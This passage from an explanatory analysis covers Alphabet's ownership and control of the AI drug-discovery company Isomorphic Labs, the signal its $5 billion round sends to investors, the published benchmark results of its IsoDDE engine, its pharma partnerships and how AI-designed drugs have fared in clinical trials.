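Alphabet may also have wanted outside investors to help Isomorphic keep its staff. Alphabet can pay Isomorphic's scientists in its own shares, but Isomorphic's performance barely affects the price of those shares. If Isomorphic's value doubled from $50 billion to $100 billion and Alphabet owned 75%, the gain would be about $3 per Alphabet share. Alphabet earned $14.24 a share in the first half of 2026. An Isomorphic share would roughly double in value, so a grant of Isomorphic shares gives scientists a much stronger reason to stay until the drugs succeed. Such grants are easier to value, and more convincing to employees, when outsiders have recently bought shares in the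 company. Neither Alphabet nor Isomorphic has given this as a reason.

### Why it keeps buying

Alphabet's executives have said more about why they support Isomorphic than about why they want other investors. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet presented Isomorphic as one of its "moonshots", ambitious projects meant to keep Alphabet from settling for small improvements. In the May release, Porat said Isomorphic had made "extraordinary progress" and that the money would help to "bring important interventions to market with greater speed". Porat did not say why Alphabet wanted partners or how large a stake it meant to keep.

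The simplest explanation for the repeated purchases is that Alphabet wants to limit its dilution. Under the assumptions used here, it would have entered the Series C owning 56% to 64% of Isomorphic if it had bought nothing in the first two rounds, and 81% to 84% with the purchases that its accounts suggest. At a $50 billion valuation, a difference of about 20 percentage points is worth some $10 billion, several times what the Alphabet group appears to have paid in those two rounds. That gain is only on paper and depends on the reported valuation being roughly right.

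Alphabet's investment also reassures the other investors, who would worry more if Alphabet declined than if Thrive did, because Alphabet knows the company better. It saves Hassabis time too, since a round fills much faster when the largest shareholder is ready to take a large part of it. He told Bloomberg in May that he had gone back to Thrive because "we didn't want to spend months road-showing", according to Quartz.

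## How Alphabet's control could change

Alphabet probably owns about two-thirds to four-fifths of Isomorphic, but that stake is only a rough guide to how much control it has. Controlling a company means being able to choose most of its directors, who hire the chief executive, approve the budget and decide when to raise money. A shareholder with more than half the votes can normally do that, but its percentage of the votes can differ from its percentage of the shares.

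### Shares, votes and board seats

Alphabet itself, for example, had 12.23 billion shares in July 2026, in three classes with identical rights except for voting. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. The 835 million Class B shares make up less than 7% of the total but carry 59% of the votes. Most of them belong to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

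Isomorphic could give Alphabet's shares extra votes in the same way. Its investors could also sign an agreement letting Alphabet appoint, for example, four of seven directors regardless of how many shares it owns. Under either arrangement, Alphabet could fall to 40% of the shares and still control the company.

An owner with far more than 50% may also have to share control. Buyers of preferred shares usually get a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. These vetoes protect their money without giving them a say in daily business. If Greenoaks and Sequoia had stronger vetoes, covering the annual budget or the choice of chief executive, Alphabet could own 75% of Isomorphic and still need their agreement to run it. Isomorphic has not said what its investors can block. British companies must publish their articles of association,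 the rules they run by, but investors often put their vetoes in a separate private agreement.

Under British company law, shareholders with more than 50% of the votes cast can appoint or remove a director. Changing the articles of association takes 75%, so holders of just over 25% can block a change. Estimates of Alphabet's stake fall on both sides of 75%. If each share carries one vote, Alphabet could change the articles alone with 76%, but would need another shareholder's support with 74%. These thresholds would matter less if the investors hold shares in an American parent of the British company. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies are registered, a simple majority can usually approve a merger, and investors rely more on negotiated vetoes.

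Alphabet is unlikely to lose its majority soon. If Isomorphic sold 10% of itself in each future round and the Alphabet group bought nothing, the group's stake would fall below half after five rounds if it started at 80%, or after three if it started at two-thirds. Isomorphic has announced three rounds in under twenty months, so this could happen within a few years, but Alphabet has bought shares in every round so far.

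### What the British register shows

Companies House asks British companies to name anyone who controls them. This includes any person or company with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or with the right to appoint most of the directors. The register gives the size of a holding only as a range.

| Band | What that share of the votes normally allows |
|---|---|
| More than 25%, up to 50% | Blocking a change to the articles |
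| More than 50%, less than 75% | Also appointing and removing directors |
| 75% or more | Also changing the articles without anyone else's support |

In December 2025, nine months after Thrive's first investment, Endole still listed Alphabet Inc. as the controller of Isomorphic Labs Limited, company number 13223825. It also listed a single shareholder, but that count may date from before Thrive invested.

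CorpSignals, another company-data site, however, listed no owners in about May 2026 and said that every shareholder had less than 25%. That is almost certainly wrong. Alphabet owned the whole company until March 2025, and the $600 million round, to which Alphabet also contributed, was the only one with outside investors before CorpSignals summarized the register. To push Alphabet below 25%, outsiders would have had to buy more than three-quarters of Isomorphic for less than $600 million, which would have valued it at under $800 million.

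The filings listed on the two sites also suggest that CorpSignals' data is incomplete. A company has to file a notice when someone stops being a controller. Between Endole's summary and CorpSignals', Isomorphic seems to have filed only its yearly confirmation statement, dated 23 February 2026. The statement was filed "with updates", which could suggest a new owner, but the two share issues in 2025 would explain it. Isomorphic also reported updates in February 2025, after issuing shares the previous September, and reported none in February 2024, after a year without issuing shares.

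Alphabet's name on the register is good evidence that it controls Isomorphic Labs but poor evidence of how much it owns, because even a correct entry could hide a lot of outside ownership. If Alphabet has a majority stake in a holding company, it counts as indirectly holding all the shares that the holding company owns. Suppose Alphabet owned 60% of an American holding company, outsiders owned 40%, and the holding company owned all of Isomorphic Labs Limited. The register would list Alphabet in the top band, 75% or more, and would not list the outsiders.

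The list of directors makes a holding company more likely. According to Companies House, Isomorphic Labs Limited still had its two original directors in November 2025. They are Kenneth Yi, an American lawyer whose listed address is Alphabet's California headquarters, and Valentine Bohan, an executive whose listed address is Google's Dublin office. Endole also links Yi to DeepMind Holdings and Bohan to Fitbit, both part of the same group. CorpSignals still counted two directors in 2026. Neither Hassabis nor anyone from Thrive is a director.

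A board like that handles a subsidiary's paperwork. Thrive had just led a $600 million round and seems unlikely to have accepted such a board as the one that sets Isomorphic's strategy. Investors probably negotiated any board seats at a parent company, which would fit Sifted's 2024 report that an American entity owned by Alphabet held the British company's shares. Alternatively, Thrive may have asked for no seat and bought its shares directly.

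Isomorphic Labs' *Cookie Policy* still calls the company "a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet Inc.", but the policy is out of date and gives a registered office that the company left in October 2023. The company's *Privacy Notice* (2025), last updated in October 2025, has the current address.

The British company's 2025 accounts, which were due by 30 September 2026, should be better evidence than either data site. They should identify any holding company, because British accounts normally name the immediate parent and the ultimate controlling party. They should also indicate how much of the first outside round reached the British company, which had only £26 million in the bank at the end of 2024.

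### How control appears in Alphabet's accounts

Under American accounting rules, a parent company consolidates a subsidiary it controls, meaning it reports all of that subsidiary's revenue, costs, assets and debts as part of its own. If Alphabet owns 75% of Isomorphic and Isomorphic loses $400 million, Alphabet includes the full $400 million in its operating results. It then attributes $100 million of the loss to the other shareholders on a later line of its income statement.

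Alphabet uses two tests to decide whether it controls a company. Under the voting test, the investor with more than half the votes usually has control. Under the other test, which applies when votes are a poor guide to control, the investor in control is the one that directs the company's most important activities and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Alphabet could therefore have to consolidate Isomorphic even with less than half of the votes. If other investors gained strong enough vetoes over ordinary decisions, Alphabet could also have to stop consolidating Isomorphic while still holding a majority of the votes.

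Alphabet reports Isomorphic's results in its Other Bets segment, which had revenue of $382 million in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from driverless taxis and internet services. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* describes the segment as a collection of operations that "are not individually material". Its examples include the ageing-research company Calico and the research laboratory X, but not Isomorphic. The notes on subsidiaries and outside interests in Alphabet's second-quarter filing do not mention Isomorphic either.

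Outsiders' share of a consolidated company is called a noncontrolling interest. Alphabet reports one total of these interests for all its subsidiaries, and that total rose from $3.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $7.1 billion at the end of June 2026. The increase is close to the $3.76 billion that outsiders paid for shares in Alphabet's subsidiaries during those six months. The total reflects money paid in and later profits and losses, not what the shares might sell for. At a $50 billion valuation, a 25% outside stake in Isomorphic would be worth $12.5 billion, more than the June total for all subsidiaries.

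The $558 million that Alphabet reported for the second quarter covers only companies it controls. If some of that money came from Isomorphic's sale of shares in May, Alphabet was still consolidating Isomorphic then.

When Alphabet consolidates a subsidiary, its own accounts also include the cost of that subsidiary's staff shares. In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet took a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation at Waymo, whose valuation was rising. A jump in Isomorphic's valuation could lead to a similar charge if its staff have awards tied to its share value, though Isomorphic employs far fewer people than Waymo.

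If Alphabet lost control, it would remove Isomorphic's revenue, costs and cash from its own accounts and record its remaining stake at market value. It would report any excess over the stake's book value as a profit, even if it had sold no shares. For example, if Alphabet's interest had a book value of $4 billion and it kept 49% of a company worth $50 billion, its stake would be worth $24.5 billion and it would report a gain of about $20.5 billion.

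A gain that size would be useful publicity but would hardly change Alphabet's finances. Alphabet reported $136 billion in gains on its shareholdings in the first half of 2026, much of it from companies it doesn't control. If Alphabet lost control of Isomorphic but kept significant influence, it would normally report its share of Isomorphic's profit or loss on a single line.

Alphabet plans a similar change at GFiber, its internet-access business. It agreed in March 2026 to put GFiber into a new company in return for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion loan note and a 49.99% stake. Alphabet expects to complete the deal in late 2026 and then stop consolidating GFiber. It says it will no longer direct the business, despite keeping almost half of it.

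### Waymo and Verily

Waymo and Verily, a health-technology company, also began inside Alphabet and took outside money. Alphabet kept control of Waymo but gave up control of Verily.

| Company | Rounds that included outsiders | Alphabet's position |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About $3.2 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2026 | Majority owner, in control |
| Verily | $800 million in 2017, $1 billion in 2019, $700 million in 2020, $1 billion in 2022, about $300 million in 2026 | Minority owner since 2026 |
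| Isomorphic | $600 million in 2025, $2.1 billion and $5 billion in 2026 | Probably majority owner, in control |

Waymo's $16 billion round in February 2026 valued it at $126 billion, so the new shares made up about 12.7% of the company. Outsiders seem to have bought only a small part of them. Alphabet's accounts show that it received $3.2 billion from outsiders for shares in all its subsidiaries that quarter. The Alphabet group must therefore have supplied at least $12.8 billion, or 80% of the round, assuming the investors paid in full that quarter. Outsiders would have bought at most about 2.5% of Waymo, and Alphabet's percentage would have gone up if it had owned less than 80% beforehand.

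Waymo therefore had outside investors for six years and raised more than $27 billion without Alphabet losing its majority. Isomorphic's Series B looks similar, since the same kind of calculation suggests that the Alphabet group supplied nearly three-quarters of the money. Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Temasek have also invested in Waymo, so they presumably knew what it was like to be a minority shareholder alongside Alphabet when they bought into Isomorphic.

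Verily, whose first big outside investor was Temasek, is closer to Isomorphic's business. Alphabet kept control of Verily through four rounds worth $3.5 billion. Verily then cut jobs, closed its medical-device business and concentrated on health data and AI. In early 2026 it raised about $300 million, and Alphabet became a minority shareholder.

Alphabet's accounts reflect the change. Its general description of Other Bets still lists Verily's healthcare services among the segment's main sources of revenue, but its second-quarter filing mentions only driverless taxis and internet services. The segment's revenue fell from $823 million to $793 million in the first half of the year, although Waymo was expanding. Alphabet has not published the size of its remaining stake in Verily or its exact stake in Waymo.

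The size of a round is therefore a poor guide to who controls a company afterwards. Verily left Alphabet's control with a far smaller round than Waymo's, apparently because Alphabet was willing to let it go. Success does not necessarily lead to separation, either. Alphabet kept control of Waymo, the business with the clearest commercial momentum, and gave up control of Verily, which had struggled to find a direction. If Isomorphic's drugs work, Alphabet will have more reason to keep control, unless a separate company could attract money or partners that Alphabet can't provide.

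### Hassabis's three jobs

Hassabis is chief executive of Isomorphic, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He gave up the chief executive's job at DeepMind on 5 August 2026, though some accounts still describe him as running it. He and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, announced the change that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), and 9to5Google quoted their messages to staff in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis handed "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, who now reports to Pichai.

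After stepping down as DeepMind's CEO, Hassabis kept a senior title there and still advises its leaders, while Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president. The practical change may have been small, since Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day, according to Peers in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, treated Hassabis's move as part of a larger restructuring after delays to Google's models and several prominent departures.

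The change gives Hassabis more time, though he may not spend it on Isomorphic. Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at all kinds of mental work. Hassabis told staff that improving human health was the most important use of AI and that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world".

Hassabis is both Isomorphic's chief executive and a senior Alphabet executive, which ties the two companies together however many shares Alphabet owns. When they negotiate over technology or computing, outside shareholders would want directors without ties to Alphabet, or at least their own lawyers, to check the deal. Hassabis could keep both jobs if Isomorphic became independent, but investors might then ask whether his first loyalty was to Isomorphic.

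Isomorphic depends on Hassabis less for daily management than for his appeal to investors. Isomorphic Labs' *Meet the people leading Iso* described Colin Murdoch, then president, as responsible for running the company day to day. If Jaderberg, the current president, has the same duties, Isomorphic could function with a part-time chief executive, as it has in practice since 2021. It would be much harder to replace Hassabis as the person investors want to back.

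### AlphaFold and computing power

Isomorphic owns some of its technology outright. By August 2026 it had 21 patents and patent applications in its own name, along with 38 trademark entries, according to the intellectual-property database IPqwery. More than half of the patents and applications concern predicting how molecules bind to their targets. Isomorphic would also keep IsoDDE if it became independent of Alphabet.

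Isomorphic's rights to DeepMind's work are less clear. Anyone can use AlphaFold 2 commercially, so Isomorphic would keep access to it after leaving Alphabet. But when DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, it allowed outsiders only non-commercial use. Isomorphic, which helped develop the model, can use it to design drugs for sale, while a rival has to build its own version or find another model.

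Isomorphic and DeepMind have not published the agreement behind that arrangement. Isomorphic's rights might be permanent, or they might end if Alphabet lost control. Access to future models is probably more important than access to AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic says it has already surpassed. If DeepMind makes another breakthrough in biology, Isomorphic could expect early access as a sister company, but as an independent company it would need a contract guaranteeing that access. Investors who paid a price based on the DeepMind connection presumably asked about these terms.

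Belonging to Alphabet has also given Isomorphic an advantage in computing from the beginning. When the company launched, Fortune (2021) wrote that few competitors had its access to "almost unlimited computing power" through the group. In November, when Bloomberg asked Hassabis about problems at Nvidia that had worried some AI companies, he said Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", according to Dina. Google designs its own AI chips, so Isomorphic can rely less on Nvidia than most of its rivals.

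Alphabet manages its data centres centrally and charges its segments for computing, mostly according to how much they use. It does not charge them for some shared AI research, including the development of its general models. Other Bets, the segment that includes Isomorphic, may therefore benefit from research whose cost appears elsewhere in Alphabet's results. Isomorphic's costs could rise if it had to pay for the same research as an outside customer.

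An independent Isomorphic could still buy computing from Google, which sells its chips and cloud services even to direct competitors such as Anthropic. Getting good prices and priority would be harder. When chips are scarce, a sister company run by Alphabet's chief scientist is better placed than an ordinary customer. Isomorphic could protect itself by signing a long contract before any separation.

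### A separate company, or a shared bill

Alphabet might be preparing Isomorphic to become a separate company, perhaps a publicly listed one. In May, Hassabis did not rule out a full separation. Isomorphic has its own brand, patents and partnerships, and it plans to build its own clinical trials organisation. Its outside investors will eventually need a way to sell their shares, and a listing would let the venture funds do so gradually.

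Alphabet has also made a great deal of money from companies it doesn't control. At the end of June it held about $94 billion of shares in SpaceX. The Verily and GFiber deals show that it was willing to give up control of two Other Bets in a single year.

Most of the evidence about Isomorphic itself suggests that Alphabet wants others to share the cost while it stays in charge. Alphabet has invested in every round and probably put far more into the Series B than the outsiders did. The British company's directors were still Alphabet's people after the first outside round. In August, Alphabet gave Isomorphic's chief executive a bigger role in the parent company, an unlikely step if it were preparing him to leave. In March, Alphabet's finance chief said that Google DeepMind's research supports the whole group and named Waymo and Isomorphic as two of the businesses that build on it.

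Isomorphic is also under no financial pressure to list quickly. If it spent $1 billion a year, the Series C alone would last five years. Public investors would want trial results, or at least a trial under way, and Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg a new date for the company's first trial.

Alphabet could keep control of Isomorphic even if it listed the company. When Intel listed the driving-technology company Mobileye in 2022, it kept more than 90% of the shares and nearly all the votes. If Alphabet owned 75% of Isomorphic and the company sold the public new shares equal to 15% of all shares after the sale, Alphabet would still have about 64% and would choose the directors. The venture funds could also begin to sell their shares after a listing.

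For now, the better explanation is that Alphabet is sharing costs while keeping control. A partial listing in a few years would fit this, and seems more likely than a complete break. Hassabis giving up his Alphabet posts, or Isomorphic signing long-term contracts for DeepMind's technology and Google's computing, would be a more useful sign of a coming break than Alphabet's stake in Isomorphic. Isomorphic would need those contracts before it could safely leave.

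## What the investors' decision says about the company's prospects

Investors had a chance to see private data before they put $5 billion into Isomorphic at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Their decision looks like good evidence about the company's prospects, because professional investors should not pay so much unless that data is encouraging.

The less likely Isomorphic was to raise this money with mediocre science, the more the round should change your view of its prospects. Suppose you thought beforehand that Isomorphic had a 20% chance of becoming a great drug company. If a future great company could raise this money 90% of the time and a lesser one 60% of the time, the round should raise your estimate to only about 27%. If the lesser company could raise it just 10% of the time, your estimate should rise to about 69%. These numbers are invented, but 60% seems closer to the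 truth than 10%, because with a Nobel laureate in charge and Alphabet behind it, Isomorphic could probably have raised a lot of money on ordinary results.

### What a well-known backer predicts

Companies with experienced venture investors do better on average than other start-ups. This could be because those investors choose well, or because they help the companies afterwards. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) separated the two effects using a model of how investors and companies pair up. He found that both helped explain why these companies went public more often, but the pairing of better investors with better companies mattered almost twice as much as the investors' influence.

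Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, isolated the effect of investors' help by studying new airline routes that shortened the trip between an investor and a company it had already backed. The investor had chosen the company before the route opened, so any later improvement probably came from the extra attention. The companies produced more patents and were more likely to go public or be acquired.

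Famous venture firms may be less skilled at choosing companies than they look from their records. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, found that venture firms whose first investments did well continued to do better than others, though the advantage faded. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which the firms could not keep doing. Those successes then seem to have helped the firms keep doing well by giving them access to better deals.

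These findings apply only loosely to Isomorphic. Every large technology investor already knew about the company, so finding it took no special skill. The hard part was getting shares in an oversubscribed round. Isomorphic also needs less help than most start-ups. The studies mainly define success as a public offering or a sale, which a biotech company can achieve years before anyone knows whether its drugs work.

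Investors with access to a company's private information also make large mistakes. Sequoia and Temasek both backed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and wrote off about $214 million and $275 million respectively. Temasek said it had spent around eight months checking the company, including its audited accounts. FTX's managers deceived their investors. There is no sign of similar deception at Isomorphic, but the company could still be honestly mistaken about its drugs.

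### Backing a company that will probably fail

An investor can expect Isomorphic to fail and still be right to buy its shares. Suppose a fund pays $500 million for 1% of the company. The fund's managers think there is a 75% chance that the shares become worthless and a 25% chance that Isomorphic is worth $800 billion in ten years. In the second case, the stake would be worth $8 billion, before any later dilution.

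expected value = 0.75 × $0 + 0.25 × $8 billion = $2 billion

That is four times the original cost, or about 15% a year, which would be an attractive return even though the fund expects to lose everything three times out of four. If it made ten such investments with independent results, it would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

The example also shows how optimistic the investors have to be. Eli Lilly became the first drug company worth $1 trillion in November 2025, so a value of $800 billion would put Isomorphic among the most valuable drug companies in history. The result also depends heavily on the probability, which nobody can measure. If it is 10% instead of 25%, the expected value falls to $800 million and the annual return to less than 5%.

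The decision to invest suggests that the investors see a real chance of enormous success, but not necessarily that they think success is likely. Investors with very different opinions of the science could have made the same decision. A patient or partner can learn very little from it about whether a particular drug will work.

### What investors could have examined

Isomorphic has not said what it showed investors. In a deal of this size, investors normally sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to private files. Those could include laboratory measurements for the leading molecules, animal studies of dosing and toxicity, correspondence with regulators, and records of the milestones partners have paid for.

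They could also have tested the technology directly. A laboratory could have used IsoDDE to predict the structures of proteins with drug molecules attached, choosing structures it had already worked out but not published. Isomorphic could not have trained its models on the answers or chosen the easiest examples. Nobody has reported such a test, although it would cost little compared with a $500 million investment.

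Even the lead investors probably couldn't see some of the evidence. Partners such as Lilly may not allow Isomorphic to reveal which proteins they are working on. There was also no data on how the company's drugs behave in people, because no one has taken any of them.

### IsoDDE's published results

Isomorphic published some of the technology's results in a 27-page technical report on 10 February 2026. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade-press article, gives the main figures. In the table, Boltz-2 is an open-source model from MIT, and FEP+ is commercial software that calculates binding strength from physics.

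| Task and benchmark | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule on a protein, least familiar structures (Runs N' Poses) | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein (FoldBench) | 76.0% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Fitting an antibody to its target at high accuracy, 334 new examples | 39% correct | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Estimating binding strength (FEP+ 4) | Correlation of 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
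| Estimating binding strength (OpenFE) | Correlation of 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Estimating binding strength, blind test (CASP16) | Correlation of 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets from the sequence alone | Score of 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding cryptic pockets only | Score of 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The first row is the most impressive, because drug designers often want to work on proteins unlike any a model has seen. The antibody result matters for Isomorphic's plan to move into biologics. That result improved to 59% when the researchers ran the model 1,000 times with different random starting points, so Isomorphic can get better predictions by spending more on computing.

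The binding results are more mixed. On the FEP+ 4 benchmark, IsoDDE's predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in line. The predictions account for about 72% of the variation between molecules, compared with 61% for the physics software. On OpenFE, the two methods are practically tied. IsoDDE still has an advantage there because it does not need a laboratory-made structure of the protein, and Isomorphic Labs described it as much faster and cheaper than physics-based methods.

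The weakest figure is for finding cryptic pockets, one of the abilities Isomorphic has promoted most. The pocket score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real sites or predicts false ones. Isomorphic's score of 0.17 is higher than that of the open-source competitor P2Rank, but still low. Isomorphic also reported that IsoDDE found a hidden site on the protein cereblon from the sequence alone, but researchers had already discovered that site.

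Outside scientists were impressed by IsoDDE but frustrated by how little they were told about it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he added. DeepMind had described the AlphaFold models at length in journals, but the IsoDDE report contains little information on how to reproduce its results, and outsiders cannot run the model.

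They also disagree about where the improvement comes from. Diego del Alamo of Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much extra data had helped. Gabriele Corso, a co-developer of Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was making gains with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass."

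Investors should care where the improvement comes from. Competitors may need years to catch up if it depends on data that only Isomorphic can get. If it comes mainly from better methods, they could work those out themselves, much as open models nearly matched AlphaFold 3. Jaderberg credited a combination of computing, data and algorithms and said the company would not reveal the recipe. That secrecy protects whatever lead Isomorphic has, but it also means outsiders can't judge how long the lead will last.

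### Programmes without names

Isomorphic Labs has more than 20 drug programmes, but BioSpace noted in May that the company had not disclosed any molecules. The company did not name one in its November release either. It said its technology was "yielding positive preclinical results" in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in its partners' work, but gave no targets, measurements or animal data.

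A "positive" result at this stage could be anything from a molecule binding its target strongly in a test tube to one shrinking tumours in mice without harming them, even at several times the effective dose. The second result is much harder to get and is much stronger evidence for the drug, though many cancer drugs that work in mice do nothing for patients.

Companies have good reasons to hide early molecules, since a competitor could copy the idea or file a patent on something similar, so the silence is not a bad sign. But it means the release can't support the investors' judgement, because readers would have to trust the company about the results in question. The number of programmes is also a poor measure of progress. Twenty projects at the idea stage would be worth less than three with molecules ready for human testing, and Isomorphic has not said how many of its projects are at each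 stage.

### What the drug companies have paid

Large drug companies are arguably better judges of Isomorphic than its investors, because they can make molecules designed with IsoDDE and test them in their own laboratories.

| Partner | Announced | Work | Upfront payment | Conditional payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion, plus royalties |
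| Novartis | January 2024, expanded February 2025 | Small molecules, three targets at first | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets and more than one type of drug | Not published | Not published |
| MSD | November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not published | Not published |

The upfront payments that Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced were less than 3% of what the company could receive from its first two deals before royalties. Fortune (2024) reported the limits on the conditional payments, as well as royalties of up to "low double digits", or a little over 10% of sales. The largest payments in such deals usually depend on a drug being approved and selling well.

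The deals are limited evidence of the company's prospects because the upfront payments were small. Novartis had sales of about $50 billion in 2024, so its $37.5 million upfront payment was less than 0.1% of that. It could treat the deal as a cheap experiment that might produce valuable drugs.

Novartis's expansion of the partnership is better evidence about Isomorphic's prospects than the original agreement. Novartis added up to three more programmes after about a year, when it had already seen Isomorphic's molecules and could have left the partnership as it was. This suggests that experienced chemists found Isomorphic's designs useful, but it doesn't show that the drugs will work in patients.

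MSD, known as Merck in the United States and Canada, announced its collaboration with Isomorphic two days after the Series C. MSD will supply data for IsoDDE and handle preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, also emphasised that the deal combines MSD's data with Isomorphic's engine. A major drug company was evidently willing to share some of its private data, which Isomorphic needs. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) said that the deal includes an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties, but gave no amounts.

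The Series C investors may have known that the MSD deal was close when they agreed to invest. If so, their decision already took the deal into account, and treating the deal as a separate reason for confidence would count it twice.

### No human trial yet

Isomorphic has already postponed its first trial once. *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (Fortune, July 2025) reported that the company was preparing to test its drugs in people. The company had hired a chief medical officer in June 2025, and its target for the first trial was the end of that year. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the target to the end of 2026, according to the trade publication R&D World.

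In November Hassabis would not give Bloomberg a new date. He said regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027, Dina reported. *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) said the submissions were for the company's first cancer programme. Isomorphic had not announced a trial by early December, so it will probably miss the target.

A delay of a year or so is common in drug development and doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. The company might have wanted a better molecule or another safety study. Still, it promises to make drug design faster and more predictable, and it has been unable to predict when its own first drug would reach patients. The Series C investors presumably knew the reason for the delay and invested anyway, which counts modestly in the company's favour.

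The first trial may be more informative than most. Early trials usually test safety in healthy volunteers, but those of cancer drugs usually enrol patients, so doctors might see whether tumours shrink while they are still working out the dose. Even so, useful results are unlikely before 2028.

### How other AI-designed drugs have done in people

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026, according to Bloomberg. A drug normally has to pass three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a much larger group.

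*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded. That is about 88%, compared with 52% for drugs in general from 2011 to 2020, according to a study by the industry group BIO. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, slightly above the general rate of 29%, but ten drugs are too few to show a difference. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reported better results in phase 1 and doubts about whether the advantage would last.

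If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 52% to 88% and success rates in later phases stayed the same, a drug entering trials would have about a 13% chance of approval instead of about 8%. That would be a large improvement for a company with many drugs. But the gain could disappear if AI mainly helps more molecules pass phase 1 that are harmless but later turn out not to work.

The individual results are mixed.

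| Drug | Role of computing | Trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2a, 71 patients with lung scarring | Acceptable safety and early signs of benefit, 2025 |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus and Schrödinger, now Takeda) | Mainly physics-based simulation | Two phase 3 trials, about 1,800 patients with psoriasis | Both succeeded, 2025 |
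| REC-994 (Recursion) | AI picked an existing compound from images of cells | Phase 2, 62 patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe, but no lasting benefit; dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | AI chose the target | Phase 2a, 91 patients with eczema | No better than placebo, 2023 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | AI identified the candidate | Early trial in the nerve disease ALS | Did not advance |

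Rentosertib is the best test of AI design in this group. Over twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging because the disease usually makes the lungs steadily worse. But the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and it had so few patients that the margins of error for the two groups overlap.

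Zasocitinib has the strongest clinical results, but it is a questionable example of an AI-designed drug. Its designers relied heavily on simulating the physics of binding and less on machine learning. If it counts, computer-aided design has already produced a drug that works. Zasocitinib may also be the most relevant success for Isomorphic, since IsoDDE is meant to do such calculations better and faster.

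The failures are less relevant than they look. In two of the other three, AI was used to choose the target or find a use for an existing compound, while Isomorphic's main strength is designing molecules. But Isomorphic also has to choose targets for its own drugs.

### Earlier rounds of this size

Few biotech companies have raised even $1 billion in one private round, and those that raised the most have fared very differently. Altos Labs, the previous record holder, started in January 2022 with $3 billion to study how to rejuvenate cells. It hired several famous scientists and published research on animals, but by the end of 2025 it had reported no results from patients. Its backers expected to wait a long time, so the lack of patient results isn't enough to call it a failure, but it does show that a record sum can't speed up basic biology much.

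GV and Andreessen Horowitz, two of the firms now backing Isomorphic, were also among the first backers of EQRx, a biotech company that planned to develop cheaper versions of expensive kinds of drugs. EQRx raised $500 million in one round in January 2021 and another $1.3 billion later that year by merging with a listed shell company. The company's plan failed, and in 2023 Revolution Medicines bought EQRx to get the more than $1 billion it still had in the bank, and dropped most of EQRx's drugs.

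Roivant Sciences is a more encouraging example. It raised $1.1 billion in August 2017, in a round led by SoftBank's Vision Fund, to develop many drugs through separate subsidiaries. Within weeks its best-known subsidiary reported that the subsidiary's Alzheimer's drug had failed. Roivant survived because it had other drugs, and in 2023 Roche agreed to pay $7.1 billion for another subsidiary, Telavant, which was developing a drug for inflammatory bowel disease.

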